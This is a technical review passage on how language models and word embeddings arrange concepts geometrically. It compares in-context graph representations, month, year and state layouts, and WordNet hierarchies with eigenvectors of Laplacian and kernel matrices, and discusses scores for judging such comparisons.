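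Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid and gave the list of visited words to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. The prompt contained no other description of the grid. They also tried a hexagonal grid and a ring. For the ring, the prompt listed randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

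Each layer of the model produces a vector, called an activation, at every position in the prompt. Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the last 50 positions and ran principal component analysis on the averages. When the prompt was long enough, the first two components from a late layer arranged the words in a recognizable grid. The model also learned to continue the walk, assigning most of the probability to neighbours of the current word.

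The words' ordinary meanings sometimes still shape the model's representations. When the days of the week were placed on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring.

Park and colleagues then compared the first two components with the second and third eigenvectors of the combinatorial Laplacian L, skipping the first eigenvector because it is constant. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles.

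They also tested whether these components affect the model's predictions. They changed only the leading components of the activation of the last word in the prompt, to match those of a different word on the graph. Then they checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

| Graph | Cosine, first component | Cosine, second component | Success, 2 components changed | Success, 3 components changed | Success, no change |
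|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 | 57% | 68% | 17% |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 | 61% | 77% | 20% |
| Hexagonal grid | 0.745 | 0.755 | 30% | 42% | 7% |

Random changes did no better than no change, so the leading components influence the prediction, though Park and colleagues call the causal link incomplete. The eigenvectors fit the hexagonal grid much less well. A cosine of 0.745 leaves about 45% of the component's squared length unexplained.

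### The energy argument

Park and colleagues explain the geometry with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy,

E(X) = Σ A_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²

where x_i is the vector for word i. As the first section showed, this is twice the disagreement score of L. They found that the energy falls as the prompt gets longer and reaches its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy starts to climb. They hypothesize that the model carries out an implicit search for low-energy vectors.

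The lists of numbers with the lowest energy are therefore L's smoothest eigenvectors. But minimizing the energy alone doesn't produce a grid, because the energy is zero when all the words have the same vector. Their theorem therefore also requires the table of vectors X to have singular values of at least ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_s. These minimums must be positive and all different, and s must be smaller than both the number of words and the number of dimensions.

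Under these constraints, the energy splits into a sum over singular directions,

E(X) = σ₁²E(u₁) + σ₂²E(u₂) + …

so each singular value σ_k shrinks to its minimum, and any without a minimum shrink to zero. The largest one goes with the list of lowest energy, which is the flat list, and the next largest with the next smoothest. Centring removes the flat list, so the first principal component is L's second eigenvector and the second component is its third. A two-dimensional picture needs at least three minimum values.

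The theorem predicts the shapes and order of the modes, but the theorist chooses their strengths, ε_k. The constraints also determine which Laplacian appears. Singular values weight every word equally, whereas weighting words in proportion to their degree would lead to the random-walk Laplacian.

Later studies that use the energy as a measurement normalize it differently. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the total squared distance between all pairs of words, so L's eigenvectors score best. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) divides it by a spread that weights each word by its degree, so the random-walk Laplacian's eigenvectors score best.

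Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, raise two objections to the energy account. The account doesn't explain why a language model would minimize the energy, and the energy never reaches zero even though zero-energy solutions are easy to find. When they scaled each layer's vectors to the same total size, the overall energy fell from layer to layer, but the energy in the smoothest modes rose.

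### Wide in the centre, narrow at the edge

Park and colleagues observe that the model's 4 × 4 grid is wider in the center and narrower at the periphery, which they call an artifact of how often each word appears. A random walk on a 4 × 4 grid visits each of the four inner nodes twice as often as each corner.

But L's eigenvectors predict a wide centre without using visits. If all the nodes within each column have the same value, the vertical links contribute no disagreement, so each row behaves like the four-node path. The mode that separates left from right therefore has the path's spacing in every row, with a centre gap 1.41 times as wide as the outer gaps. The mode that separates top from bottom has the same spacing.

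The adjacency matrix gives a ratio of 3.24, also the same as on the path. In its left–right mode, each row is the path's slope multiplied by that row's entry in the path's smoothest mode, (1, 1.62, 1.62, 1), so the middle rows are 1.62 times as wide as the top and bottom rows.

The values below are calculated from the grid alone, not taken from Park and colleagues. The last column compares each matrix's left–right mode with L's.

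| Matrix | Centre gap ÷ outer gap | Middle row's width ÷ edge row's width | Cosine with L's mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial Laplacian | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Transition matrix, random-walk Laplacian | 1.63 | 1.12 | 0.998 |
| Symmetric-normalized Laplacian | 2.1 to 2.4 | 1.37 | 0.985 |
| Adjacency matrix | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.961 |

All of these matrices predict a wide centre, so the uneven shape isn't evidence that visit frequency distorts the grid. Visit frequency could still matter if the model's spacing is more uneven than L predicts, but Park and colleagues describe the shape without measuring the spacing.

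The model's components have cosines of about 0.95 with L's eigenvectors. This shows that they slope across the grid, but it can't distinguish the combinatorial Laplacian from the other matrices. The adjacency matrix places each corner exactly on top of the nearest inner node, so its layout is clearly not a regular grid, yet its mode has a cosine of 0.961 with L's. The ring's cosines can't distinguish the matrices either, because the ring is regular.

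### The induction-circuit reply

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a known mechanism in transformers that repeats pairs of words. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the prompt, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. In a random walk, the next word is always a neighbour, so the model can always predict a valid step by repeating earlier pairs, without a map of the grid.

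The circuit uses two kinds of attention head, components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Previous-token heads copy information from the word just before. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next.

Arditi tested the explanation by setting the output of selected attention heads to zero. With all 1,024 heads intact, Llama-3.1-8B gives about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours after roughly 1,000 words.

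| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

The second result is that, without the induction heads, the model does the task badly but its activations still form a grid. Arditi infers that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour.

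To test whether mixing alone could produce the grid, Arditi gave each of the 16 nodes a random vector of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors to it. When plotted, the vectors showed a grid after this single step but not before. Individual activations in the real model also fit this explanation. For example, when "math" came after "plane", its activation tended to lie between the two words' average activations.

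Arditi also lists weaknesses in this explanation. Real heads transform a vector before adding it, and one head can pass on only part of the information. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear.

### The matrix behind the averaging

The averaging step doesn't involve any energy or any loss, but it does imply a matrix. Suppose the rows of E are the original vectors. Averaging each node's neighbours means multiplying by the transition matrix P = D⁻¹A, so the new vectors are

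(I + P)E

This is also the right average for a long random walk. Such a walk has the same statistics backward as forward, so the word before a given word is equally likely to be any of its neighbours.

Random vectors with 4,096 numbers are nearly at right angles and have nearly equal lengths, so EEᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The dot products among the new vectors are then close to a multiple of

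(I + P)(I + Pᵀ)

and the principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix after centring. On a regular graph, P is symmetric and the matrix has the same eigenvectors as all the Laplacians. An eigenvalue λ of P becomes (1 + λ)², so the smoothest modes are the strongest.

The "1 +" comes from keeping each word's own vector. A square grid has a zigzag mode with λ = −1, which alternates like the squares of a chessboard. The added 1 reduces this mode's strength to zero on a regular graph and close to zero on the grid. Self-edges had a similar effect in networks that memorized a graph, where they weakened the zigzags.

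The grid isn't regular, so one round of averaging doesn't exactly give the eigenvectors of P. The left–right mode after one round also has a wide centre, with a centre gap about twice as wide as the outer gaps and middle rows 1.24 times as wide as the edge rows. Its cosine with L's left–right mode is 0.991. If many layers repeat the averaging, the modes approach the eigenvectors of P and the ratio of centre to outer gap falls to 1.63. In the limit, the theory leads to the random-walk Laplacian instead of the combinatorial one.

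It also works for the ring. When the prompt is a series of separate pairs, about half of the words follow a word from an unrelated pair. Over a long prompt, these unrelated words add nearly the same average vector to every node, and centring removes this vector.

Yang and colleagues developed a more detailed theory of repeated averaging. They assume that a layer's attention is a blend of four patterns, in which a word attends to earlier copies of itself, to its neighbours on the graph, to all words or to the first word of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to earlier copies, graph neighbours and the first word together makes up more than 72% of the total. They do not explain why the model has these patterns.

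In Yang and colleagues' theory, a word attends to all earlier occurrences of its neighbours, so neighbours that appear more often get more weight. For a node on the grid's border, the weights are 2/9 for a neighbouring corner, 3/9 for a neighbouring border node and 4/9 for the inner node. Previous-token heads would give each of them 1/3. Yang and colleagues prove that, as the prompt and the number of layers grow, this averaging suppresses all but the smoothest modes of the reweighted graph.

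They argue that the periphery is compressed because of the reweighting, not visit frequency as such. But the weights are visit frequencies, and the direction of the effect depends on which eigenvectors they plot. They plot those of the symmetric-normalized matrix, for which the centre gap is 2.8 times as wide as the outer gaps. Their theorem, however, describes the word vectors after multiplication by the square root of each node's reweighted degree. Undoing that multiplication reduces the ratio to about 1.3, making the spacing more even than in the grid from L.

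The different mechanisms give similar pictures because the graphs are symmetrical. On a square grid, the two smoothest non-flat modes are always a left–right slope and an up–down slope, and the choice of matrix changes only the spacing.

### Whether the model uses the geometry

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the model uses the grid to predict valid neighbours or only forms it as a by-product. Deleting the three directions of activation space that contained most of the grid lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads lowered it to 28%, and doing both lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

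Ransome concludes that the geometry is only part of how these heads help the model. The evidence is also consistent with the model not using the geometry as a map. The same directions carry information about the previous word, which an induction circuit needs, so deleting them could damage the circuit directly.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the graph for a different task, and they call the learned geometry largely "inert". After the random walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" and asked the model to apply it to a new word. Four open-weight models reached only about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The activations also reflected the graph less closely in the examples than in the walk.

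More examples in the prompt may lead models to use the graph. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) finds this effect when the whole format is repeated several times, with each walk followed by its own worked examples. The paper leaves out graphs shaped like a line, because a model could solve the two-step task on them by copying the word from two positions earlier.

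Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested whether a model merely copies local transitions or represents the whole graph. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When each graph supplied half of the text, both shapes appeared in the activations, in orthogonal directions. They argue that a circuit that copies local transitions would produce a single blend of the two shapes.

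That argument is not decisive, because the two graphs can still have separate modes after averaging neighbours over such a prompt blends their transition matrices. For example, if the grid's smoothest modes are nearly orthogonal to the ring's, both sets can remain in the blend with reduced strength.

Their energy measurements also fit poorly with the plots. The ring became clearer between 200 and 1,400 words, but its degree-normalized energy rose from 0.785 at short context to 0.828, when it should have fallen. A perfect circle of 16 nodes would have an energy of 0.08, and unstructured vectors about 1.07. The plots show only two directions, while the energy counts all of them, so most of the variation in the activations apparently doesn't follow the ring.

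The next experiment used 200 pairs of prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended on the same word. Replacing the last word's activation in the ring prompt with the one from the grid prompt moved the model's preference from the ring's neighbours towards the grid's. The preference moved 60% of the way when the replacement was made at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30.

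In the late layers, the replacement also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against pure copying. But the 1,400-word grid prompt almost certainly contained those pairs, so an induction circuit could have retrieved them there, and the transplanted activation would then carry the result.

A second intervention added one fixed vector to the activations in new ring prompts instead of transplanting a whole activation. The vector was five times the average difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 prompts of each kind. Adding it moved the preference 45% of the way toward the grid, while random directions and differences computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The vector had much less effect on specific links that the prompt had not shown.

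Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms operate together, with induction circuits recalling local transitions and other activations representing which graph the model is in. The steering result is evidence for a general signal that distinguishes the grid from the ring, but such a signal need not encode either graph's layout. The researchers leave it to future work to measure how the angle between the model's directions and the Laplacian's eigenvectors changes with the mixture of the two graphs, the measurement most relevant to spectral predictions.

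## Months, years and word hierarchies in natural text

In the prompt experiments, the researchers chose the graph, so they knew the right shape in advance. Natural text has no such graph, so to predict how a model arranges the months, a theorist has to measure how often they occur together and look for a pattern. Karkada and colleagues found that in English Wikipedia, how far two months' co-occurrence departs from chance depends mostly on the time between them.

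### The symmetry assumption

Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together, and p_i the separate probability of word i. For a family of words such as the months, Karkada and colleagues assume that

P_ij = p_i p_j g(distance between i and j)

where the same function g applies to every pair. January and February then exceed chance by the same factor as November and December. Distance wraps around the year, so December and January are also neighbours. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same amount changes nothing.

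The word frequencies cancel in both PMI and M\*, leaving log g for PMI and 2(g − 1)/(g + 1) for M\*. Every entry depends only on distance, so the modes on a ring are sines and cosines, and the lowest-frequency sine–cosine pair places the months on a circle.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the assumption on text8, a small Wikipedia corpus, after separating the month of May from the verb "may". They replaced each entry of M\* with the average over all pairs of months the same distance apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation among the original entries.

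### One month that is far more common

Raw counts keep the factor p_i p_j. Suppose a corpus mentions December ten times as often as any other month, and two months occur together g = 1 + 0.5 cos(30° × months apart) times as often as chance predicts. Then g is 1.43 for neighbouring months and 0.5 for opposite months.

With the other months' frequency set to 1, the raw table equals the dot products of the vectors

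p_i (1, 0.71 cos θ_i, 0.71 sin θ_i)

where θ_i is the month's angle around the year. Without p_i these points form a circle. With it, December's vector is ten times as long as it should be. After centring, the first two principal components squeeze the other eleven months into a patch 0.8 wide and 1.4 high, and put December 11 units to one side. The first component mostly separates December from everything else. The second is still an exact sine wave, because that wave is zero at December and the extra frequency multiplies zero.

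| Matrix | Entry for months i and j | Length of December's vector ÷ length of another month's |
|---|---|---|
| Raw co-occurrence probabilities | p_i p_j g | 10 |
| Normalized adjacency matrix S | √(p_i p_j) g | 3.2 |
| PMI | log g | 1 |
| M\* | 2(g − 1)/(g + 1) | 1 |

The word frequencies come from the whole corpus, not just the months' table. S divides by the square root of each word's frequency, which removes only part of the distortion.

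The real word "may" is usually a verb, which causes a different problem that normalization can't solve. If nine in ten uses are the verb, and the verb occurs near months only as often as chance predicts, May's ratio to another month is 0.9 + 0.1g instead of g. Its ratio to April falls from 1.43 to 1.04, where 1 is chance. Karkada and colleagues therefore leave May out when they calculate the principal components of their word embeddings.

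When words are about equally common, normalization matters much less. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) applied principal component analysis directly to records of which months appeared in long chunks of Wikipedia text. It also found a circle, although the covariance used in this analysis keeps the factor p_i p_j. So a circle of months alone doesn't show that a network normalizes for frequency.

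### How strong each wave is

The function g determines the strengths of the modes. Karkada and colleagues found that M\* for the months falls off roughly exponentially with time. They use the kernel

C(Δ) = Σ exp(−|Δ + 2n| / σ)

where Δ is the time between two months, a full year has length 2, and σ sets how quickly the association fades. The sum runs over all whole numbers n because a mention of January near April can refer to last January or next January. For many evenly spaced words, the predicted amplitude of the pair with n waves around the year is

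a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

Slow waves are always stronger than fast ones. With twelve words, the strength (the squared amplitude) of a wave that repeats n times a year is proportional to 1/(1 − 2q cos(30° × n) + q²), where q is the factor by which the association shrinks each month. If the association halves each month, the pair with two waves a year has 0.51 times the strength of the slowest pair, so its circle has 0.72 times the radius. A three-dimensional plot includes one component of that second pair, which bends the slowest pair's circle into a saddle.

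The fit has two known gaps. First, the exponential doesn't match the diagonal entries, which record how often a month occurs near itself. Karkada and colleagues note that adding a constant to the diagonal leaves the eigenvectors and their order unchanged, but it alters the ratios between the strengths. Second, embeddings with untied weights follow |M\*|, but the researchers fitted the kernel to M\* because it is easier to measure. They say this is why their predictions usually miss the absolute size of the modes, although the relative sizes look right.

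Storan and colleagues compared the predicted and measured positions of the months along the first four principal components. After rotating each plane to the best fit, they found an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart in the first plane and 66° apart in the second, compared with the theory's predictions of 30° and 60°.

Both studies computed these word embeddings from the eigenvectors of the measured M\* instead of training them with word2vec. The comparisons therefore test only whether M\* has the assumed symmetry. The evidence that training follows M\* is still the earlier comparison with word2vec on Wikipedia.

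### Years, which do not wrap around

Historical years form a path instead of a ring. Karkada and colleagues again use an exponential kernel, exp(−|Δ|/σ), now with the first year at −1 and the last at 1. The modes are still waves, but a whole number of them no longer has to fit. The wave that separates early years from late ones is sin(kx), with k given by

k = π − arctan(σk)

A result about trees connects this kernel to the graph matrices. Nagar (2017), in *Eigenvalue monotonicity of q-Laplacians of trees along a poset*, quotes a lemma by Bapat, Lal and Pati. Take any tree, and build the matrix whose entry for nodes i and j is q raised to the power of their distance. Its inverse is

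[I + q²(D − I) − qA] / (1 − q²)

where D and A are the tree's degree and adjacency matrices. A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, and the largest eigenvalues of one correspond to the smallest of the other. When q = 1, the expression in square brackets is the combinatorial Laplacian D − A. When q is close to 0, it is close to I − qA, which has the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix.

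Years form a path, which is a tree, so the lemma covers them. The earlier section on paths described each matrix by the value it gives an imaginary node beyond each end. That value equals the end node's value for the combinatorial Laplacian and zero for the adjacency matrix. For the exponential kernel, it is q times the end node's value, which falls between the two.

The exact position of the peak depends on how far the association reaches relative to the length of the path. If co-occurrence fades by a factor of e over half the full range of years (σ = 1), the early-to-late component peaks 77% of the way from the middle to the end, and its value at the last year is 90% of the peak. If the same fading takes only a tenth of the range (σ = 0.2), the peak is 59% of the way to the end, and the value at the last year is 47% of the peak. With a Laplacian of the path, which encodes only the links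 between consecutive years, the peak would be at the end in both cases.

The Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many articles about the wars, which make those years statistically different from others. The theory also implies that a linear formula can estimate the date from the leading components. For evenly spaced words on a line, the formula's squared error should shrink at least as fast as one over the number of components, and the embeddings for 1900 to 2020 roughly followed that rule.

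They also tested the 48 contiguous US states, which are not evenly spaced, so they calculated the modes numerically. A kernel that depends only on the distance between two states' centres gave modes that vary slowly across the map, similar to those in the word embeddings. The researchers chose the kernel's two parameters by eye but report that the overall pattern hardly depends on them.

### Erasing the links between months

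So far the predictions have used only the months' own block of M\*. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle really depends on that block. Their abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In the experiment itself they edited the matrix, setting P_ij = p_i p_j for every pair of months, which makes the whole block zero. (Cutting the sentences would have pushed many of the entries toward −2, and would also have changed the counts for other words.)

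The researchers then factorized the edited 25,000-word matrix into 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, again with May left out of the calculation. The dot products between the months' embeddings closely matched the values they had erased.

A graph of the twelve months can't explain this result, because after the edit it has no links. The information must come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near December than near August, and the reverse is true of "beach". In the researchers' model, the time of year t is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. Word i has a favourite season t_i and occurs at time t with probability

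P(i | t) = p_i [1 + h(t − t_i)]

where h is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = p_i p_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K(Δ) is the average of h(u)h(u + Δ) over the year. The symmetry assumption now follows from the model, and it applies to every seasonal word, not just to the months.

A calculation shows how the other words restore the circle. Suppose the months and some additional seasonal words are spread evenly around the year, and each matrix entry is the cosine of the angle between two words. Setting the entries between months to zero gives a matrix with a strong pair of positive modes, which still arranges all the words by season, and a weaker pair of negative modes, which cancels the dot products among the months.

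| Additional seasonal words | Size of the negative modes ÷ size of the positive modes | Radius of the months' circle ÷ original radius |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 120 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1,200 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that the embedding keeps only the positive pair. With enough dimensions and untied weights, an embedding would also keep the negative pair, and the products between months' word vectors and context vectors would return to zero. An embedding of moderate size leaves out such weak modes, so the circle remains.

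Karkada and colleagues make the same argument for a general kernel. The eigenvalues of the seasonal modes, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit always changes the same 144 entries, so its effect on the leading eigenvectors shrinks to zero as the number of seasonal words grows.

Their further tests support this. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months from an edited matrix. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough. The error fell as one over the square root of the number of words when the words were chosen from the 100 most seasonal, and more slowly when they were chosen at random.

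For natural text, the relevant matrix is therefore the one for the whole vocabulary, truncated to the embedding's dimension. Before truncation, its entries for the months can look quite different from what the months' embeddings reproduce. This problem did not arise for networks that memorize a graph, because the graph's nodes are their entire vocabulary.

Prieto and colleagues found a similar dependence on dimension with another loss. They trained autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. In an artificial dataset with twelve features, correlated like months on a ring, the features formed a circle when the compressed layer was small. With twelve dimensions, the network stored each feature in its own direction and the circle disappeared. A linear autoencoder gives equal strength to every mode it keeps, so when it keeps all of them, every pair of features is at right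 angles. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months again formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in the same direction as December.

### Word hierarchies

Months and years have an obvious order. General and specific terms form a tree instead, in which each word names a kind of the thing above it, as "owl" does under "bird". Nava and Wyart took such trees from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. They assume that co-occurrence relative to chance depends, on average, only on the number of steps between two words in the tree. In Wikipedia, the average entry of M\* was close to

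1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

Each step reduces the entry to about 29% of its previous value. M\* still fell with distance among pairs whose nearest common ancestors were equally deep, so the decline was not just a side effect of how specific that ancestor was.

For a tree in which every branching word has two children, they proved that the eigenvectors take two forms. In one, all words at the same depth have the same value. In the other, the values are opposite on the two sides of one branching point and zero outside the branches below it. If the kernel is positive and falls with distance, the leading eigenvector has the same sign everywhere. The leading splits then go from coarse to fine, separating plants from animals before birds from fish.

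The kernel on a seven-word tree can be worked out exactly. The top word is "organism", with "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". The fitted kernel gives these leading modes:

- all words with the same sign: 3.47
- plants against animals: 2.71
- flower against tree, and bird against fish: 1.80 each
- a second mode that depends only on depth: 1.73

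The last two lines are so close that a little noise could mix them.

### The kernel and the tree's own Laplacian

Nodes in a tree have unequal degrees. In the seven-word tree, "organism" has two neighbours, "plant" and "animal" have three each, and the bottom words have one each. The candidate matrices therefore give modes with different shapes. The table compares how far "bird" and "animal" are from the centre along the mode that separates plants from animals.

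| Matrix | Bird's distance ÷ animal's distance |
|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix, symmetric-normalized Laplacian | 0.71 |
| Fitted kernel for M\* | 0.87 |
| Transition matrix, random-walk Laplacian | 1.22 |
| Combinatorial Laplacian | 1.37 |

The fitted kernel puts the general word "animal" farther out than "bird", and the combinatorial Laplacian does the opposite. The lemma that Nagar quotes explains the difference. Here q is 0.29, so the inverse of the kernel weights the degrees by only q², or about 0.08, and its eigenvectors are closer to those of the adjacency matrix. If the association between words weakened less with each step, q would be nearer 1 and the eigenvectors would move toward those of the combinatorial Laplacian.

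The kernel and the combinatorial Laplacian rank the seven modes in the same order, but their first modes differ. The Laplacian's first mode is constant across the words, while the kernel's gives "organism" and "animal" nearly the same value and "bird" only 0.6 times the value of "animal".

The kernel and the Laplacian also respond differently to words outside the seven-word tree. Adding the rest of WordNet doesn't change the kernel's entries for these seven words, because the distances among them stay the same. But "animal" has many more children in the full database, and each one raises its degree, so a Laplacian prediction depends on whether the theorist uses the small tree or the full one.

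### Testing the hierarchy

Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees, up to 5,000 for each top word, and compared the kernel's leading eigenvectors with those of the embeddings. They measured the overlap between the spaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors, for every k from 1 to 15, because noise can rotate individual eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. Only 21 words in their vocabulary could be the top word of a full 15-word tree, compared with 144 for seven-word trees.

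The overlap was clearly higher than when words were shuffled across the vocabulary. It was also higher than in a stricter control that kept each tree's own vectors but assigned them to the wrong positions, though for seven-word trees this held only for most top words. A kernel that falls as a power of distance worked too, so the exponential form is not essential.

As with the months, the researchers built the word embeddings from M\* instead of training them. The shuffled controls show that position in the tree matters, but they don't distinguish the kernel from a Laplacian. In the seven-word tree, the kernel's plant–animal mode has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the combinatorial Laplacian's and 0.99 with the adjacency matrix's. The theorem also requires symmetric trees, so Nava and Wyart treat WordNet's branches, which differ in size and shape, as perturbed versions of symmetric ones.

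They also tested Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. Its unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next word, matched the kernel much better than the shuffled controls did. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B matched it much less closely when the prompt was a single word such as "Animal".

Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier proposed a different explanation of the unembeddings, in which a model represents "bird" as the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement, so that changing the kind of animal doesn't affect whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart ran the same test on vectors calculated from their kernel and found that the refinements were again nearly perpendicular. That pattern alone is therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

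### From word pairs to language models

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the activation at the last word. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much as in the Wikipedia embeddings. Some of the structure came from how the model splits text into tokens. It reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. For the US states, the researchers left out the first mode because it mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

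When the prompt was only the name of a month, May stayed off the circle in every layer, but with the full sentence it moved toward its proper place over successive layers. A single table of word pairs can't represent this effect of context, because it has only one row for both meanings of "may".

These comparisons establish that language models trained on long contexts contain shapes that pairwise statistics also predict. The claim that the statistics cause the shapes is an inference. Karkada and colleagues derive their result for word embeddings, and support extending it to language models with earlier findings that these models learn simple word correlations before more complex ones. A direct test would be to train a language model on text with altered co-occurrence and see whether the geometry changes as predicted. The deletion experiment did this only for word embeddings.

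The choice of text can also determine whether the statistics contain the shape at all. Storan and colleagues examined Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model that arranges stars and constellations by their position in the sky. In text8, M\* for these names had almost no correlation with their positions (0.01). In four stargazing guides totaling only 131,000 tokens, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.45. After alignment, the objects' positions in the model had an average cosine of 0.92 with their true positions, compared with 0.55 for embeddings from the guides. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind closed that gap. The researchers could not measure M\* in the model's own training data, so they used the dot products of its activations instead. This part of the study therefore did not predict the model's geometry from text.

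Fixed prompts may also make the shapes look tidier than they are in ordinary use. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) collected short excerpts from web text, each ending in a day of the week, and projected a model's activations onto the plane of the weekday ring. Activations for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The preceding text could cause some of this scatter by shifting all seven days together, which would leave the ring intact.

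A model can also represent the months in a circle without using that circle for arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model arranges the months in a circle, but it adds 6 and 8 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, and later layers convert the sum, 14, to February.

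## How to compare predicted eigenvectors with a trained network

Two matrices can account for the grid that a language model forms from its prompt. Park and colleagues compared that grid with the eigenvectors of the combinatorial Laplacian. Karkada and colleagues calculated the layout of a 4 × 4 grid from a kernel that falls exponentially with distance. Their layout is accurate at the centre of the grid but distorted at the edges, which they say matches the earlier results. Because both comparisons succeed, neither shows which matrix the model follows. A useful score has to distinguish the candidate matrices from each other as well as from chance.

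### Four scores and what they miss

The simplest score is the cosine between a predicted mode and one principal component of the embeddings. On the four-word path, the cold-to-hot mode looks like a gradual scale under the combinatorial Laplacian and like two clusters under PMI with missing pairs set to zero. The cosine between these two modes is 0.955, so a network that followed PMI exactly would still score 0.955 against the Laplacian mode.

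Principal angles compare whole subspaces. Let the columns of U be k predicted modes and the columns of V be k principal components, with each set orthonormal. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, define the principal angles θ₁, …, θ_k as the angles whose cosines are the singular values of UᵀV. They are all zero only if the subspaces are the same. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) combines the angles into one distance, √(k − Σ cos²θ). The average of cos²θ is a convenient overlap score between 0 and 1.

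Even random subspaces overlap. Centring the vectors for the twelve months leaves eleven dimensions, where a random plane has an average overlap of 2/11, or 0.18, with any given plane. For a random ten-dimensional subspace, the average overlap is 0.91. The score also does not depend on the strengths of the modes, so a circle and a long, thin ellipse in the same plane get the same score.

The table of inner products, WWᵀ, contains both the shapes and the strengths of the modes, and it doesn't change if the embeddings rotate. Noroozizadeh and colleagues recommend it over plots for judging how global a geometry is. However, strong modes dominate the comparison. For example, if the predicted modes have strengths 10 and 1, and the network gets the first mode right and the second completely wrong, the cosine between the two tables, flattened into vectors, is still 100/101, or about 0.99.

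Comparing only the rank order of the entries can't distinguish M\* from the PMI matrix. Since M\* = 2 tanh(PMI/2) always increases with PMI, the two matrices rank all pairs identically before truncation.

Two scores can give very different impressions of the same network. Storan and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.92 for stars and constellations using the best three-dimensional subspace within the language model's first four components. With 16 components, the angle between two objects explained only 49% of the variation in inner products.

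The Dirichlet energy measures how smoothly the vectors vary over the graph, and computing it requires no eigenvectors. But the energy also falls if all the vectors shrink or become alike. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with centred and rescaled vectors and got similar but noisier results, especially on rings. They also measured the energy in separate components. In the experiment with scrambled weekdays, it fell in the third and fourth components, which contain the new ring.

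Rescaling the disagreement score can favour one matrix over another. On the four-word path, dividing the score by the sum of squares gives 0.59 for the combinatorial Laplacian's slope and 0.60 for the random-walk Laplacian's, so the combinatorial Laplacian does slightly better, since lower is better. If each square is first multiplied by the node's degree, the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, which favours the random-walk Laplacian.

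Minimizing the energy of an embedding Y under the constraint YᵀDY = I leads to Ly = λDy, whose solutions are the eigenvectors of the random-walk Laplacian. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) describes this method but gives the solution as the eigenvectors of L.

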